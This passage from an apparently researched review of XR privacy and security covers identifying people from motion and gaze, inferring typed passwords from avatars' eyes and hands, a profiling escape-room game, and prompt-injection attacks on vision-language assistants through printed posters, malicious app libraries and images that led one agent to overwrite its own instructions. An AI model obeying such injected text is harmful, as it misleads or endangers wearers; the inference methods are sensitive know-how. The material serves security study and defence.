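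*Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, found a slower decline. It used recordings of 183 students who met in virtual reality for eight weekly classes of about half an hour, where they mostly talked and built things. A model trained on the first six weeks was tested on the last two. It identified students 49% of the time from five minutes of motion and 78% of the time from two sessions of about 25 minutes, compared with about 0.5% by chance. Accuracy reached 100% when training and test data came from the same sessions, so a study that records everyone only once can overstate how well its method identifies people later.

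Miller and colleagues isolated the effect of delay by training a model on one week's data and testing it on another's. They estimated how often the model would rank the right student above another student picked at random, where chance is 50%. This rate fell from 86% after a one-week delay to 74% after seven weeks. Short samples from several sessions also identified people better than one long sample.

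### Recognition in a different game

The largest public collection of motion data, according to Ibragimov and colleagues, holds publicly uploaded recordings from as many as 105,000 people. It covers Beat Saber and a painting program, but each person appears in only one of them, so it cannot be used to test whether a model would recognise a Beat Saber player in another application.

Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, collected a smaller dataset for this purpose. Forty-nine people spent 10 to 15 minutes in each of five applications: two rhythm games, two shooting games and a conversation in a virtual room. The researchers trained a similarity model, which converts each stretch of movement into a list of numbers, with similar lists for stretches from the same person. This kind of model can be used on people who were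 not in its training data, and the researchers tested it on 17 of them. They compared each new stretch of movement with labelled examples and chose the name on the closest match.

The model was right 78.5% of the time across the five applications. Other researchers have cited this as the accuracy of recognising people from one game to another, but it is not that. The labelled examples came from all five applications, including the one under test, so the model could compare Beat Saber with Beat Saber. The separate results are far apart:

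| Labelled examples from | One short sample | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The same application | 83.1% | 100% |
| A different application | 18.0% | 30.8% |

With 17 people, guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The two shooting games were similar enough that the model exceeded 50% accuracy across them after ten minutes. According to Schach and colleagues, *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar figure, about 30% across two games, compared with over 90% in some cases within one game.

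Schach and colleagues called the present threat to privacy "moderate at best". In the journal version, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2026) added that the risk is likely to grow quickly as models generalise better. The 18% may understate even the present threat, because the researchers gave the model only changes in movement relative to the head, which removes the player's height and most of the information about reach. An attacker would keep both. Height is much the same in a shooting game as in a rhythm game, and it would help a lot in telling 17 people apart. The 18% is better read as a measure of how well style of movement alone identifies people from one game to another. However, each person did everything in one visit with the same model of headset, which probably made the task easier.

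Some evidence suggests that motion can still identify people when they switch headsets. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 ball-throwing experiment that compared people across three headsets. Its equal error rate, the error rate when the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often, was between 1.38% and 7.78%. The activity was the same on every headset, however. No study here changed the game, the headset and the month together, as would happen when tracking a stranger across virtual reality.

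Frizzo and colleagues' own benchmark, from April 2026, used recordings of 71 people who played Half-Life: Alyx for about 45 minutes on each of two days. Players walk, shoot, reload and solve puzzles, so their movements vary far more than in Beat Saber. The researchers trained eight kinds of neural network on the first day's recordings and tested them on the second day's, when the players were in a different chapter. They scored each network by how high it ranked the right person. Networks that look for short local patterns did best, along with a newer kind designed for long sequences. Transformers, the type behind most language models, did worst, probably because 71 people supply too little data to train them. All eight improved with longer recordings and did best with accelerations rather than positions.

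One of the best networks has 1.4 million parameters, which take up less than 6 megabytes at four bytes each. A headset could easily run it, so a login system would not need to send motion data to a server, and a game could identify its players without creating suspicious network traffic. The benchmark did not include the decision-tree method that Nair and colleagues used, so it does not show whether neural networks now outperform that method.

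### Motion as a login

Identifying people by their motion worries players who want to stay anonymous, but it is useful to a bank or employer that wants to know who is wearing the headset. Typing a password on a virtual keyboard is slow, and *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) proposes motion as a substitute that needs no extra scanner. Verifying a login is easier than the leaderboard search in one respect, because the system compares the wearer only with the person they claim to be. But the system must also reject strangers, which a closed-set classifier never does.

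A headset can also use motion to keep checking who is wearing it after login. If a nurse logs in and hands the headset to a visitor, a password system will not detect the change. *Towards Zero-trust Security for the Metaverse* (2023) argues for continuous checks that lock the headset as soon as the rightful user takes it off. Jeon, Lim and Kim (2025) built a system that checks the wearer's identity from ordinary grabbing, pointing and typing, and tested it with 24 people. It learns from the movements of the owner and a few other people, who stand in for attackers.

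A system that tested the wearer every ten seconds and wrongly rejected the owner 1% of the time would raise an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour. It would have to combine several checks before locking anything, and an intruder could use the headset in the meantime. Accuracy also falls over time, so the system would soon shut out its owner unless it was retrained. But if it kept retraining, it might learn the movements of a colleague who often borrowed the headset.

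The most serious objection to motion-based login is that BeatLeader players have already published the movements such a system would check, and they can't replace their way of moving as they could a leaked password. Old recordings become somewhat less useful to an attacker as people's movements change, but the same change makes it harder for the system to recognize the owner. *Motion Passwords* (Rack, Schach and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution in which users write a password in the air. The system can then check both the word and how it is written, and a user whose word leaks can at least choose another.

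Motion data can also make an ordinary password leak worse. Ibragimov and colleagues describe an attacker who has the password to one account and uses the movements recorded under it to find the same person's other accounts. If the owner reused the password, the attacker can get into those accounts too.

### Replayed and synthetic motion

An attacker with a recording of someone's movements can use software to send it to the server as though it came from a live headset, without having to imitate the person. A single check at login is unlikely to detect this, because the movements really are the account owner's. Continuous checking adds limited protection, since a 20-minute recording can pass 20 minutes of checks. A better test asks for a movement the recording cannot contain, such as reaching for a target in an unpredictable place, because the replayed arm will reach for the wrong spot.

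That defence fails if the attacker can generate new movement in the owner's style. In *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion*, Wang and McMahan (2026) worked on a related problem because researchers need more data than they can afford to collect. They paired recordings of people assembling virtual construction toys, aligned each step of the task in time and averaged the two paths to create 100 artificial people. In a mixed group of 100 real and artificial people, a classifier matched 92% and 91% of samples to the right person on the two tasks, compared with 93% and 94% when all 100 were real.

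The classifier mistook an artificial person for one of the two originals in only 1.5% to 6.9% of cases. Averaging is therefore a poor way to impersonate someone, and Wang and McMahan did not try to use it that way. It looks more useful for inventing people, such as filling a game with fake players who each seem to move in their own way. Wang and McMahan also did not test whether a more capable generator could copy a chosen person well enough to log in as them.

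*MoSign* (Che, Carr and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using a secret key, rather than the body, as proof of identity. Software has already disguised the movements of each user's avatar, and the user wants to prove who they are to one chosen party, the verifier, without revealing it to everyone else. The user and the verifier share the key. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the user's software combines it with the key and the time to produce a 63-bit code. The software hides this code in the style of the avatar's movement, where only someone with the key can read it.

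To do this, MoSign passes the movement through a model that separates what the person is doing from how they do it, and describes the "how" with 256 numbers. Normally these numbers are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. MoSign keeps their sizes random and uses the code, scrambled with the key, to set whether each is positive or negative. Without the key the signs look random too, so an observer cannot tell that the avatar is carrying a code. A detector that Che and colleagues tried did no better than chance. The code changes every ten seconds, and a recording becomes useless soon afterwards.

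The verifier may have only a video of the avatar and have to estimate the movement from it. Che and colleagues recovered 81% of the code's bits this way, or about 51 of the 63, compared with the 31 or 32 expected from guessing. With direct access to the motion data, they recovered 99% of the bits from virtual reality recordings after the disguise was applied.

MoSign has to process a whole ten-second stretch of motion before it can release any of it, which rules out live uses such as conversation or sword fighting. It also proves only that someone holds the key, so a thief can sign the movements of any avatar until the owner replaces the stolen key.

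## Laboratory experiments: what gaze, hands and reactions reveal

Laboratory experiments can test whether a headset wearer's movements reveal a typed password, because the researchers know what each participant typed and can check every guess against it. Beat Saber leaderboard recordings cannot show this, because players don't type passwords during the game.

### Typed text in an avatar's eyes

Vision Pro wearers can also type on a virtual keyboard by looking at a key and tapping their fingers. The operating system does not let apps access the keyboard or the gaze data. In a video call, however, the wearer appears as a Persona, a lifelike avatar whose eyes move with the wearer's own, and anyone on the call can record it. *GAZEploit* (Wang, Zhan et al., 2024) tested whether such a recording reveals what the wearer types.

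Of the 30 participants, 23 joined a Zoom call from the headset and, in random order, logged in to a Google account, sent messages, changed a passcode, watched a video, talked to people and played a game. Fifteen participants, including eight from the first group, typed whole sentences. The researchers' software had only the video of the avatar. It detected typing with 98.1% accuracy by looking for less blinking and a regular gaze pattern within a small area. The software then treated each pause of the gaze as a key press and estimated the keyboard's position from where the pauses fell. It found 12,428 of 12,839 key presses and reported 2,039 that never happened.

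| Text typed | Right key on the first guess | Right key among five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 92.1% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 86.1% |
| Passwords | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Passcodes | 59.1% | 73.0% |

The study's main result, over 80% accuracy, allows the software five guesses per key. That is accurate enough to read messages, because a dictionary rules out most letter combinations. Of the 1,215 words the software separated correctly, it identified 858, after an average of 4.3 guesses.

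A dictionary doesn't help an attacker guess a random password. Wang and colleagues calculated that their method, with five guesses per character, reduces the possibilities for a 12-character password from 3.2 × 10²¹ to 5¹², or about 240 million. The password is among these only if the five guesses include the right character in all 12 positions. If each position has a 77% chance and errors are independent, this is true of about 4% of passwords (0.77¹²). The true share may be higher, because a misplaced keyboard would cause many errors in some passwords and leave others unaffected. Even when the password is among the 240 million, a website that limits login attempts would not allow millions of guesses.

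Passcodes are more vulnerable. The software guessed the full six-digit code on the first attempt in 8.3% of cases, within four attempts in 16.6% and within 32 attempts in 25.0%. Thirty-two random guesses would succeed 0.003% of the time. These percentages are rough because the participants used only 24 different codes, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues reported the problem to Apple, whose security team reproduced the attack. Apple (2024) released the fix in visionOS 1.3 on July 29, 2024. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the headset now suspends the Persona while the virtual keyboard is active. This protects typing on the system keyboard, but presumably not on a number pad that an app draws itself. The attack did not break Apple's rule that apps receive no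 gaze data, because the operating system itself was broadcasting a picture of the eyes.

### Typed text in an avatar's hands

People who work in virtual reality for hours often prefer a real keyboard. For *Can Virtual Reality Protect Users from Keystroke Inference Attacks?* (2023), Yang, Bhaskar and colleagues asked 15 people aged 21 to 53 to each type about 500 words of business email while wearing a Meta Quest Pro. The headset tracked 46 points on their hands about 60 times a second so that an avatar could reproduce the movements. The attacker knew that the text was English but had no examples of the person's typing and did not know the keyboard's layout.

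The software made rough guesses at the keys from the finger movements and the usual sequences of letters in English. It then used the most reliable guesses to train a neural network on each person's typing style. With help from an automatic spelling and grammar checker, it recovered 91.3% of the keys on average, and between 86% and 98% for 13 of the 15 people. It did worse on the other two because the headset tracked their hands badly. One person's fingertip positions overlapped in the data, and the other kept all fingers at roughly the same height, so the software could not reliably detect when a key was pressed or which finger pressed it. Better hand tracking, which headset makers want for other reasons, would therefore make the attack more accurate.

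Those results come from the full motion data on the victim's own headset, which few attackers could obtain. Yang and colleagues also tested the attack on recordings of the avatar as another user would see it. For the participant they tested in most detail, the attack failed from one viewpoint, getting 59% to 78% of the words wrong. From two viewpoints at once, it got 17% to 21% wrong, compared with 14% from the original data. Other participants' results followed the same pattern. In a separate test with one participant, the observer's distance in the virtual room made no difference.

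These two studies do not show that hands leak more than eyes, because Yang and colleagues' participants typed emails, scientific abstracts and patents, where the statistics of English and a spelling checker can correct many errors in the recovered text. Neither would help with a random password, and the study did not test any. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore the better guide to the risk for passwords and passcodes, and Yang and colleagues' to the risk for documents. *VRSafe* (2026), a design for a safer virtual keyboard, also tries to detect logins by someone who has inferred the password from the wearer's typing, since some passwords may still leak.

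### Recognising people by their eyes

An eye tracker records gaze direction 120 to 250 times a second on the devices that Anjum and Mahmud describe. Software can use the speed of the gaze to separate fixations, when the gaze rests on one place, from saccades, the rapid jumps between them. A saccade lasting 40 milliseconds covers ten samples at 250 a second but only about three at 72 a second, so a slow tracker can detect that the eye jumped but records little about the movement itself. Eye trackers also measure pupil size from infrared images of the eye and detect blinks from the closing of the eyelids.

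Researchers have been identifying people by their eye movements since 2004. According to *Security and Privacy in Virtual Reality* (2022), one early prototype for headsets used four measurements of fixations and eight of saccades. Newer systems give the whole path of the gaze to a neural network. Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev ran by far the largest test in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (2024). They used recordings of 9,202 people, made with a headset whose eye tracking matches that of the Quest Pro. They trained the network on 6,747 people and tested it on the rest, who followed a jumping dot for 20 seconds. When the system was strict enough to accept only one impostor in 50,000, it wrongly rejected the right person 2.4% of the time.

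Much of this accuracy seems to come from the shape of the eye rather than habits of looking. The optical axis, which runs through the centre of the eyeball and the pupil, differs slightly from the visual axis, the line along which a person sees. The angle between them varies from person to person, and the headset measures it when a new wearer calibrates the eye tracker. With only the visual axes of both eyes, the network wrongly rejected 93.1% of people at the same strictness. Adding the optical axes cut this to 17.7%, and longer training accounted for most of the remaining improvement. An app that received only the wearer's gaze point would do far worse than the headline figure.

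Lohr and his co-authors also concluded that gaze alone cannot pick a person out of a sufficiently large crowd, and estimated that identification would fall to chance level among about 148,000 people. This is weak evidence of safety, because they had tested groups of up to about 5,000 and extended a curve whose mathematical form must reach zero somewhere. The model in that test was also much worse than their best one, with a false rejection rate of about 70%. If the best model's error rates held in a crowd of 148,000, a search would narrow the crowd to about three strangers (148,000 ÷ 50,000) and, 97.6% of the time, the right person. Outside researchers cannot check this, because the recordings are internal to Meta.

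The test also had only a short gap between recordings, and the evidence on longer gaps conflicts. In *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality* (2025), accuracy dropped sharply when the test recordings were 26 months newer than the training ones, and it was lowest for people watching a video. Lohr and his co-authors cite earlier work in which gaze remained distinctive for up to three years. Identifying people by gaze within a session or over a short interval is well replicated. Whether it still works after two years may depend on the task and the model.

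### Effort, interest and health

Ibragimov and colleagues found 62 papers that tested what an attacker could learn from movement, including eye movement. Forty-nine were about recognising people, eight covered health, seven covered mental or emotional states, and three covered behaviour, intentions or preferences. Far fewer headset experiments therefore support the fear that headsets will infer what wearers think or feel than the fear that headsets will recognise them.

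Psychologists have known since the 1960s that pupils widen slightly with mental effort, and people blink less when a task demands attention. In a demonstration by Wang and colleagues, the wearer blinked once in 40 seconds of typing, compared with about once every seven seconds while doing other things. But pupils respond much more strongly to light than to effort, so a dark scene in a game could be mistaken for hard thinking. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that light and the task both affect eye measurements. A closed headset may correct for light better than a laboratory camera, since its software can calculate how bright a picture it is showing to each eye and could subtract the effect.

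Interest is harder to establish than effort because shoppers look for a long time at things that puzzle or disgust them, as well as things they want. To tell these reactions apart, experimenters need to know what each person chose or felt, and to test whether the same gaze pattern predicts it in other people and other shops. Three papers are too few to establish this. Research on health also needs enough participants with the condition being studied, which most laboratory samples lack.

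### An escape room that profiles its players

*Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design* describes a game built to reveal traits, such as colour blindness, that ordinary play may not expose for hours. The game disguised tests as puzzles in a virtual office building, and players had to solve each puzzle to open the next door. One was unsolvable for people with red-green colour blindness. Others made players stretch out their arms, squat or react quickly, and some adapted questions from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test that doctors use to screen for dementia. Some rooms measured nothing and were included only to hide the purpose of the others.

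Fifty people played for 10 to 20 minutes. The researchers then compared the game's data with tape measurements, a paper version of the cognitive test and a questionnaire. They reported inferring more than 25 attributes, many with accuracies close to 100%. Some of these accuracies are less impressive when compared with what a simple guess would have achieved.

| Attribute | Correct in the study | Correct without the game's tests |
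|---|---|---|
| Reaction time above or below 250 milliseconds | 88% | About 50%, by guessing |
| Handedness | 96% | 94%, by answering "right-handed" for everyone |
| Gender | 98% | 98%, from the voice alone |
| Disability | 100% | At least 92%, by answering "none" for everyone |

The reaction-time result is good evidence that the puzzles worked, but the disability result is not, because the 50 players reported only one physical and three mental disabilities. The software inferred gender mainly from voice, so gender would be just as easy to infer from a phone call. It estimated everyone's age to within 1.5 years, but that accuracy is unlikely to hold generally. The software chose the best of many models and inputs using data from a few dozen people, so the match may be partly luck. In the Beat Saber survey, movement alone distinguished older players from younger ones only 78.3% of the time.

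An application that controls what the player sees can gather more information than one that only records. It can prompt rare behaviour, such as standing with both arms fully outstretched. A passive observer might wait a long time to measure someone's arm span, but when a puzzle called for that pose, 78% of the estimates were within 7 centimetres of the true value. The application also has the exact time a light came on, which is needed to calculate a reaction time from a recording of the hand. It can also repeat a test until the result is sufficiently certain.

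Suppose that 4% of players are colour-blind, and that 98% of them fail a certain puzzle, compared with 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 players, about 39 colour-blind players and 48 others fail, so a player who fails has a 45% chance of being colour-blind. The game can then present a second puzzle of the same kind. If the results are independent, about 38 colour-blind players and two or three others fail both, so a player who fails both has a 94% chance of being colour-blind. Passively recording a game without such puzzles would leave the chance at 4%, regardless of the recording's length.

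The study did not measure how much the puzzles added, though, because nobody played an ordinary game for comparison. The researchers also did some work by hand that a real game could automate, such as noting the passwords that players spoke aloud.

### Clues from the machine

Some of the data the escape room collected came from the equipment rather than the player's body. It located players by measuring how long messages took to travel to several servers and back. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip puts the player at most 100 kilometres further from the server. Combining the delays located 94% of players to within 500 kilometres and placed all of them in the correct state. However, the players were in only four laboratories, so it is unclear how well the method works for people with slow or indirect connections.

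The game also timed how quickly the computer did standard calculations. From this it could estimate the processor's speed to within 0.4 gigahertz for every player, and from that the computer's price range. The authors suggest that this could hint at the player's wealth, but they did not compare the estimates with players' incomes. The method would work best for headsets that rely on a separate gaming computer. All units of a standalone headset model have much the same processor, so the timing would reveal little more than which model the player bought.

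The distance between the lenses also reveals the distance between the wearer's pupils, because wearers adjust one to match the other. On one headset, the setting gave the pupil distance to within half a millimetre for 96% of players, but across all three headsets this fell to 58%. Camera and motion permissions would not prevent any of these measurements. An online game has to measure network delay to keep players synchronised, and any program can time its own calculations.

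### Volunteers and ordinary wearers

Students were overrepresented in the escape room. *GazeBaseVR, a large-scale, longitudinal, binocular eye-tracking dataset collected in virtual reality* (Lohr, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) recorded 407 people, all of college age. The main exception to these young samples is the 9,202-person gaze study, whose participants were 13 to 88 years old. Reactions, eyesight and typing change with age, so a model that works on students could fail on older people. It could also do better on a group of mixed ages, because people who differ more are easier to tell apart.

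Most of these experiments also used tasks the researchers chose. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* cites a study in which the best model recognised 90% of people from archery movements but only 68% from bowling. Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev described their gaze system as independent of the task because it did about as well when people followed a gliding dot as a jumping one. But each comparison used the same kind of dot for both recordings. They did not test whether the system could learn a person's eye movements from a jumping dot and then recognise that person as they followed a gliding one, read or shopped.

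Participants' cooperation probably made the typing attacks look stronger than they would be in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues' participants recalibrated the eye tracker and updated their Persona before they began, and Yang and colleagues gave theirs time to adjust the headset and chair. Someone at home may wear a loose headset and type amid distractions. However, an attacker outside the laboratory might have months of recordings, and practice makes wearers' typing easier to infer. In the sentence-typing test, the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' software rose by around 10% as people got used to typing with their eyes.

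Cooperation is less of a problem in the escape room, because people who play games for fun also try their best to win. A player who realized what a puzzle was measuring could fail it on purpose. But none of the 50 players could correctly name more than three of the attributes the game measured, even though the researchers had told them all that it was collecting personal information.

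## Experiments that mislead the AI or the wearer

A sheet of paper beside a staircase can make an AI model tell someone wearing camera glasses that the way ahead is flat. Other experiments have altered the questions an app sends to its AI model, the readings from a headset's sensors, or the picture on the display.

### Printed text in view of the glasses

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested prompt injection through printed text in six everyday situations. Their attacker knows what kind of place the wearer will be in, such as a stairwell, but not what the wearer will ask. For each kind of place, a language model wrote candidate texts of up to 15 words, and the researchers kept those that worked best. They tried these texts on 600 digital pictures, then printed the texts, put them up in real rooms and took more than 200 photographs with Meta glasses. Twelve VLMs from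 five companies answered questions about the pictures. The glasses only took the photographs, so the results do not describe Meta's own assistant.

Another AI model judged the answers. An attack on directions, for example, counted as successful only if the VLM gave the wrong direction without saying that it came from text in the scene. The table gives averages over the 12 models for photographs taken in bright light from up to 2 metres away. The last column shows the results after a filter blurred suspicious text.

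| Scenario | Aim of the printed text | Successful attacks | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Hide a hazard such as stairs | 49% | 8% |
| Navigation | Reverse the direction of an exit | 37% | 3% |
| Refusal | Stop the model describing the scene | 34% | 4% |
| Personal bias | Get a negative description of a person | 25% | 3% |
| Event framing | Get a negative account of a poster or notice | 12% | 2% |
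| Toxic language | Put an offensive word in the answer | 7% | 0% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B gave the attacker's answer every time in the safety, navigation and refusal scenarios. Google's Gemini 3 Flash never did so in the safety scenarios, but it described people negatively in 92% of the bias tests. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/26, so each presumably comes from 26 photographs. If so, even a measured rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate of 87%.

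The paper's abstract reports a maximum success rate of 60% in real settings, but the detailed results reach 100%. The 60% figure may be an average, because the most vulnerable model's success rates at 1, 1.5 and 2 metres average 59.5%. The maximum reported in the abstract for digital pictures is 96%.

Larger models were often more vulnerable. On safety questions, the attacks always succeeded against the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL but only 19% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning does not necessarily protect a model. However, the smaller models may have been worse at reading the text, and the success rates alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

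Distance mattered more than lighting or viewing angle. For the most vulnerable model, the success rate fell from 67% at 1 metre to 29% at 2.5 metres, while dim light reduced it only from 55% to 48%. This is probably because the text becomes harder to read, since letters look only 40% as tall at 2.5 metres as at 1 metre. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found a similar effect when varying the size of text in digital images. Enlarging the text from 6 to 10 pixels raised the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1% to 22%, and against Mistral-Large-3 from 15% to 74%. Enlarging it further made little difference. That study measured whether models complied with harmful requests, so only the pattern is comparable. Distance is a poor safeguard because a bigger poster can be read from further away.

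Sighted wearers may spot a strange notice and distrust the AI's answer. To make this less likely, Li and colleagues also printed texts in Chinese and German, and in fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, but they describe their texts as still fairly noticeable. A blind wearer who asks whether it is safe to walk ahead would not see any of them.

A false label on an object can change a model's description of the scene, even if the label contains no instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), on household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 VLMs by an average of 26%. A filter that checks only for commands would miss these labels.

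### Blurring suspicious text

The filter in the table uses character recognition to find all the text in the picture. A language model scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction, and the filter blurs anything above 0.7 before the VLM receives the picture. Averaged over all models and scenarios, this cut the attack success rate from 27% to 3%. The filter was least effective for Claude Sonnet on safety questions, where 23% of attacks still worked.

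A filter that blurred all text might do better by this measure, but the wearer could not use the glasses to read a menu or a bus timetable. Li and colleagues expect their selective filter to interfere little with ordinary use, but they give no figure for this. They also tried a more complex defence inside the VLM, which compares the model's internal representations of the blurred and original pictures and corrects those that differ most. In the navigation scenario, this defence reduced the attack's success rate from 35% to 8% on one model and from 4% to 0% on another, the same results as blurring alone.

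These tests assumed an oblivious adversary, who does not know about the defence. An adaptive adversary, who knows about the filter, could word the text like an ordinary notice to get past it. A real notice with false information is even harder to filter, because it might mislead a person too.

Finding the hostile text is difficult. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Lee and Choi (2026) gave six VLMs screenshots of web pages and asked whether any text conflicted with the user's instruction, and where it was. GPT-5.6-luna both detected and located 64% of the hostile texts, and Qwen3-VL-32B 45%. Two other models were almost equally good at ranking hostile pages above harmless ones, but one detected and located 43% of the texts and the other only 5%. Either might be adequate for a warning system, but a filter also has to locate the text, because blurring the wrong part of the picture leaves the attack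 in place.

Whether a text is hostile also depends on what the wearer wants. A sign that says "turn left" helps a wearer who asked for directions but distracts one who asked about a painting. Lee and Choi tested this by rewriting the user's instruction to agree with text that a model had just flagged. GPT-5.6-luna then accepted the text 99.9% of the time, but Qwen3-VL-32B accepted it only 59% of the time. On glasses, a filter that rejects relevant text as often as Qwen3-VL-32B did could hide a sign the wearer wanted to read.

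### Newer models and assistants that can act

Several of the 12 models, such as GPT-4o, now have successors, and no test with photographs from glasses seems to cover the newest models. However, in *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) used digital images to attack GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro while each was working on an unrelated task for a user. They tried to make the model issue an exact command to another program, which is harder than making it describe a scene wrongly. Earlier attacks that wrote instructions into the image succeeded at most 18% of the time.

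The researchers' own attack rewrites its text after each failure, and it succeeded at least 47% of the time against each of these models. The low success rate of the older attacks was therefore weak evidence of safety. Someone planning to put up a poster could do this trial and error in advance, but the poster would still have to work from an unknown angle and distance.

The damage depends on what the assistant can do. Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, an AI agent they had connected to a public chat channel. A stranger's image made the agent overwrite a file containing its own instructions, and the stranger could then use the altered instructions to run code on the owner's server. According to *VisionClaw* (2026), several recent smart glasses have agent-like abilities, but these remain specialised for tasks such as answering questions, recalling information and giving step-by-step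 guidance. If an assistant can also send messages or pay for things, a misleading poster could affect more than its spoken answers.

### A hostile library inside an ordinary app

Developers often build apps partly from other people's code, such as a library that adds three-dimensional models. *Evil Vizier* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a malicious library could do to an app's AI assistant. It assumes that the library cannot read the app's private data or cancel a question the wearer has asked, but can detect public events in the software and change objects in the shared virtual scene. Web browsers can isolate third-party code from the rest of a page, but the game engines behind most XR apps let all the code in an app share the scene.

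They demonstrated attacks on four systems. Three used such a library, while the attack on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses changed only the physical surroundings.

| System | What the attacker changed | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Quest 3 headset with GPT-4o | A second question, whose answer played over the real one | The wearer heard the wrong direction to a door |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Stickers on products and text on a screen | The assistant announced a shop's discount when asked to describe the screen |
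| Google's XR-Objects, on Android | Faint text in front of the camera view | A drink's displayed price rose to $9,999 |
| Microsoft's LLMR, on the HoloLens 2 headset | Words added to the wearer's request for a virtual object | An invisible block stopped the wearer from using other objects |

On the Quest, the wearer starts a question with a hand gesture. The software broadcast the gesture to all the code in the app, so the library could time its own question to it. In one trial, GPT-4o's safety filter correctly refused the added request as unsafe, but the wearer heard the refusal instead of the answer they wanted.

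XR-Objects labels real products with details such as price and calories. It sends its language model a screenshot that includes any virtual objects on the screen, so text too faint for the user to notice can still reach the model. Zhang and colleagues used such text to remove allergy information. LLMR uses several language models in sequence to turn a spoken or typed request into code. Altered requests made LLMR delete other objects and reveal the wearer's location, and the model it uses to inspect code stopped none of them.

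Some of the failures on the Ray-Ban glasses occurred without an attacker. When a wearer asked how to clean a pile of dishes, the assistant gave washing instructions without mentioning the mobile phone in the pile. It also recommended a microwave time for a bowl with a metal spoon in it. GPT-4o on the Quest warned about the spoon but missed the phone. Such failures may well be more common in daily life than deliberate attacks, because wearers encounter untidy kitchens more often than stickers meant to mislead the AI.

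Zhang and colleagues give examples of successful attacks on these systems, some of which are research prototypes. They do not report success rates over many attempts, so their work shows that the attacks are possible but not how reliable they are. They also did not test whether wearers would believe the false answers.

The proposed remedies are to keep the events that trigger AI queries private, to hide the assistant's standing instructions and add warnings to them, and to mark or mask virtual text before a picture goes to the model. Keeping the triggers private and marking or masking the text each remove something the attack depends on. Hiding the instructions is a weaker protection because it stops working once someone discovers them.

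They also recommend using the strongest available models. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that larger models were more easily misled, but the threats differ. A stronger model may be better at noticing a spoon in a microwave and also better at reading hostile text. As a further defence, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to look for attacks in 14 malicious requests to LLMR and in the resulting code. It caught four from the requests and four from the code. Two were caught both ways, so it caught six in total. All 14 requests were malicious, so the test does not show how many harmless programs GPT-5 would have blocked.

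### Turning off the protection against cybersickness

Software can try to detect cybersickness and adjust the picture before the sickness gets worse. In *Securing Virtual Reality Experiences*, Kundu, Denton and colleagues (2025) built such a system and then attacked it. Its neural network takes a sequence of readings from the eye and head trackers and rates the wearer's sickness as none, low, medium or high. At "none", the headset leaves the picture unchanged. At "low", it blurs areas away from the wearer's gaze. At "medium", it blurs the picture more generally to reduce the sense of motion, and at "high", it blocks the edges of the view.

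The attack replaces the readings with adversarial examples, slightly altered versions that the network rates differently. If a sick wearer's rating falls to "none", the protection never starts. The attacker can also raise the rating of someone who feels fine, which narrows their view unnecessarily.

Kundu and colleagues tested the attack on two existing sets of recordings. On the first, from 27 people in five virtual scenes, the strongest version cut the network's accuracy from 91% to 16%. On the second, from 35 people who played racing and flight games, accuracy fell from 93% to 20%. Both results are below the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common ratings, so the attack seems to push the network towards wrong answers rather than just make its answers random. The second set also contains details such as whether the player wears glasses, so the first result is better evidence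 about tampering with live sensors.

An attacker who does not know the network's internal settings can prepare the altered readings on a different network and reuse them on this one. In tests, this reduced accuracy to 37% on the first set and 51% on the second. Keeping the network secret therefore helps, but not enough to make the system dependable.

The proposed defence uses a standard technique called SHAP to calculate how much each measurement contributed to the network's rating. On the first set of recordings, eye measurements normally contributed most, but under attack head rotation became more important. A second model learned to recognise such changes. For the network whose accuracy drops are given above, it identified attacks with 87% accuracy on the first set and 92% on the second. For a slightly different network, the figures were 90% and 94%. Training and testing used the same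 three attack methods, and Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may miss new ones.

Even with 90% accuracy, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is under attack, and that the defence checks each session once and is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is an attack. It would raise about 110 false alarms for every correct one. Repeated checks during a session could reduce that ratio, but not if the same unusual habit of the wearer causes all the errors.

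Thirty people then rode a virtual roller coaster under three conditions and rated their discomfort from 0 to 10 every 30 seconds. Their average rating was 1.89 without an attack, 4.89 with one and 1.91 with both an attack and the defence. One participant felt so disoriented during the attack that he left the simulation. Another noticed the picture changing when he did not feel sick, and two reported that the defence sometimes failed. About 93% approved of the defence, but it announced each attack it found, which may have influenced their opinion.

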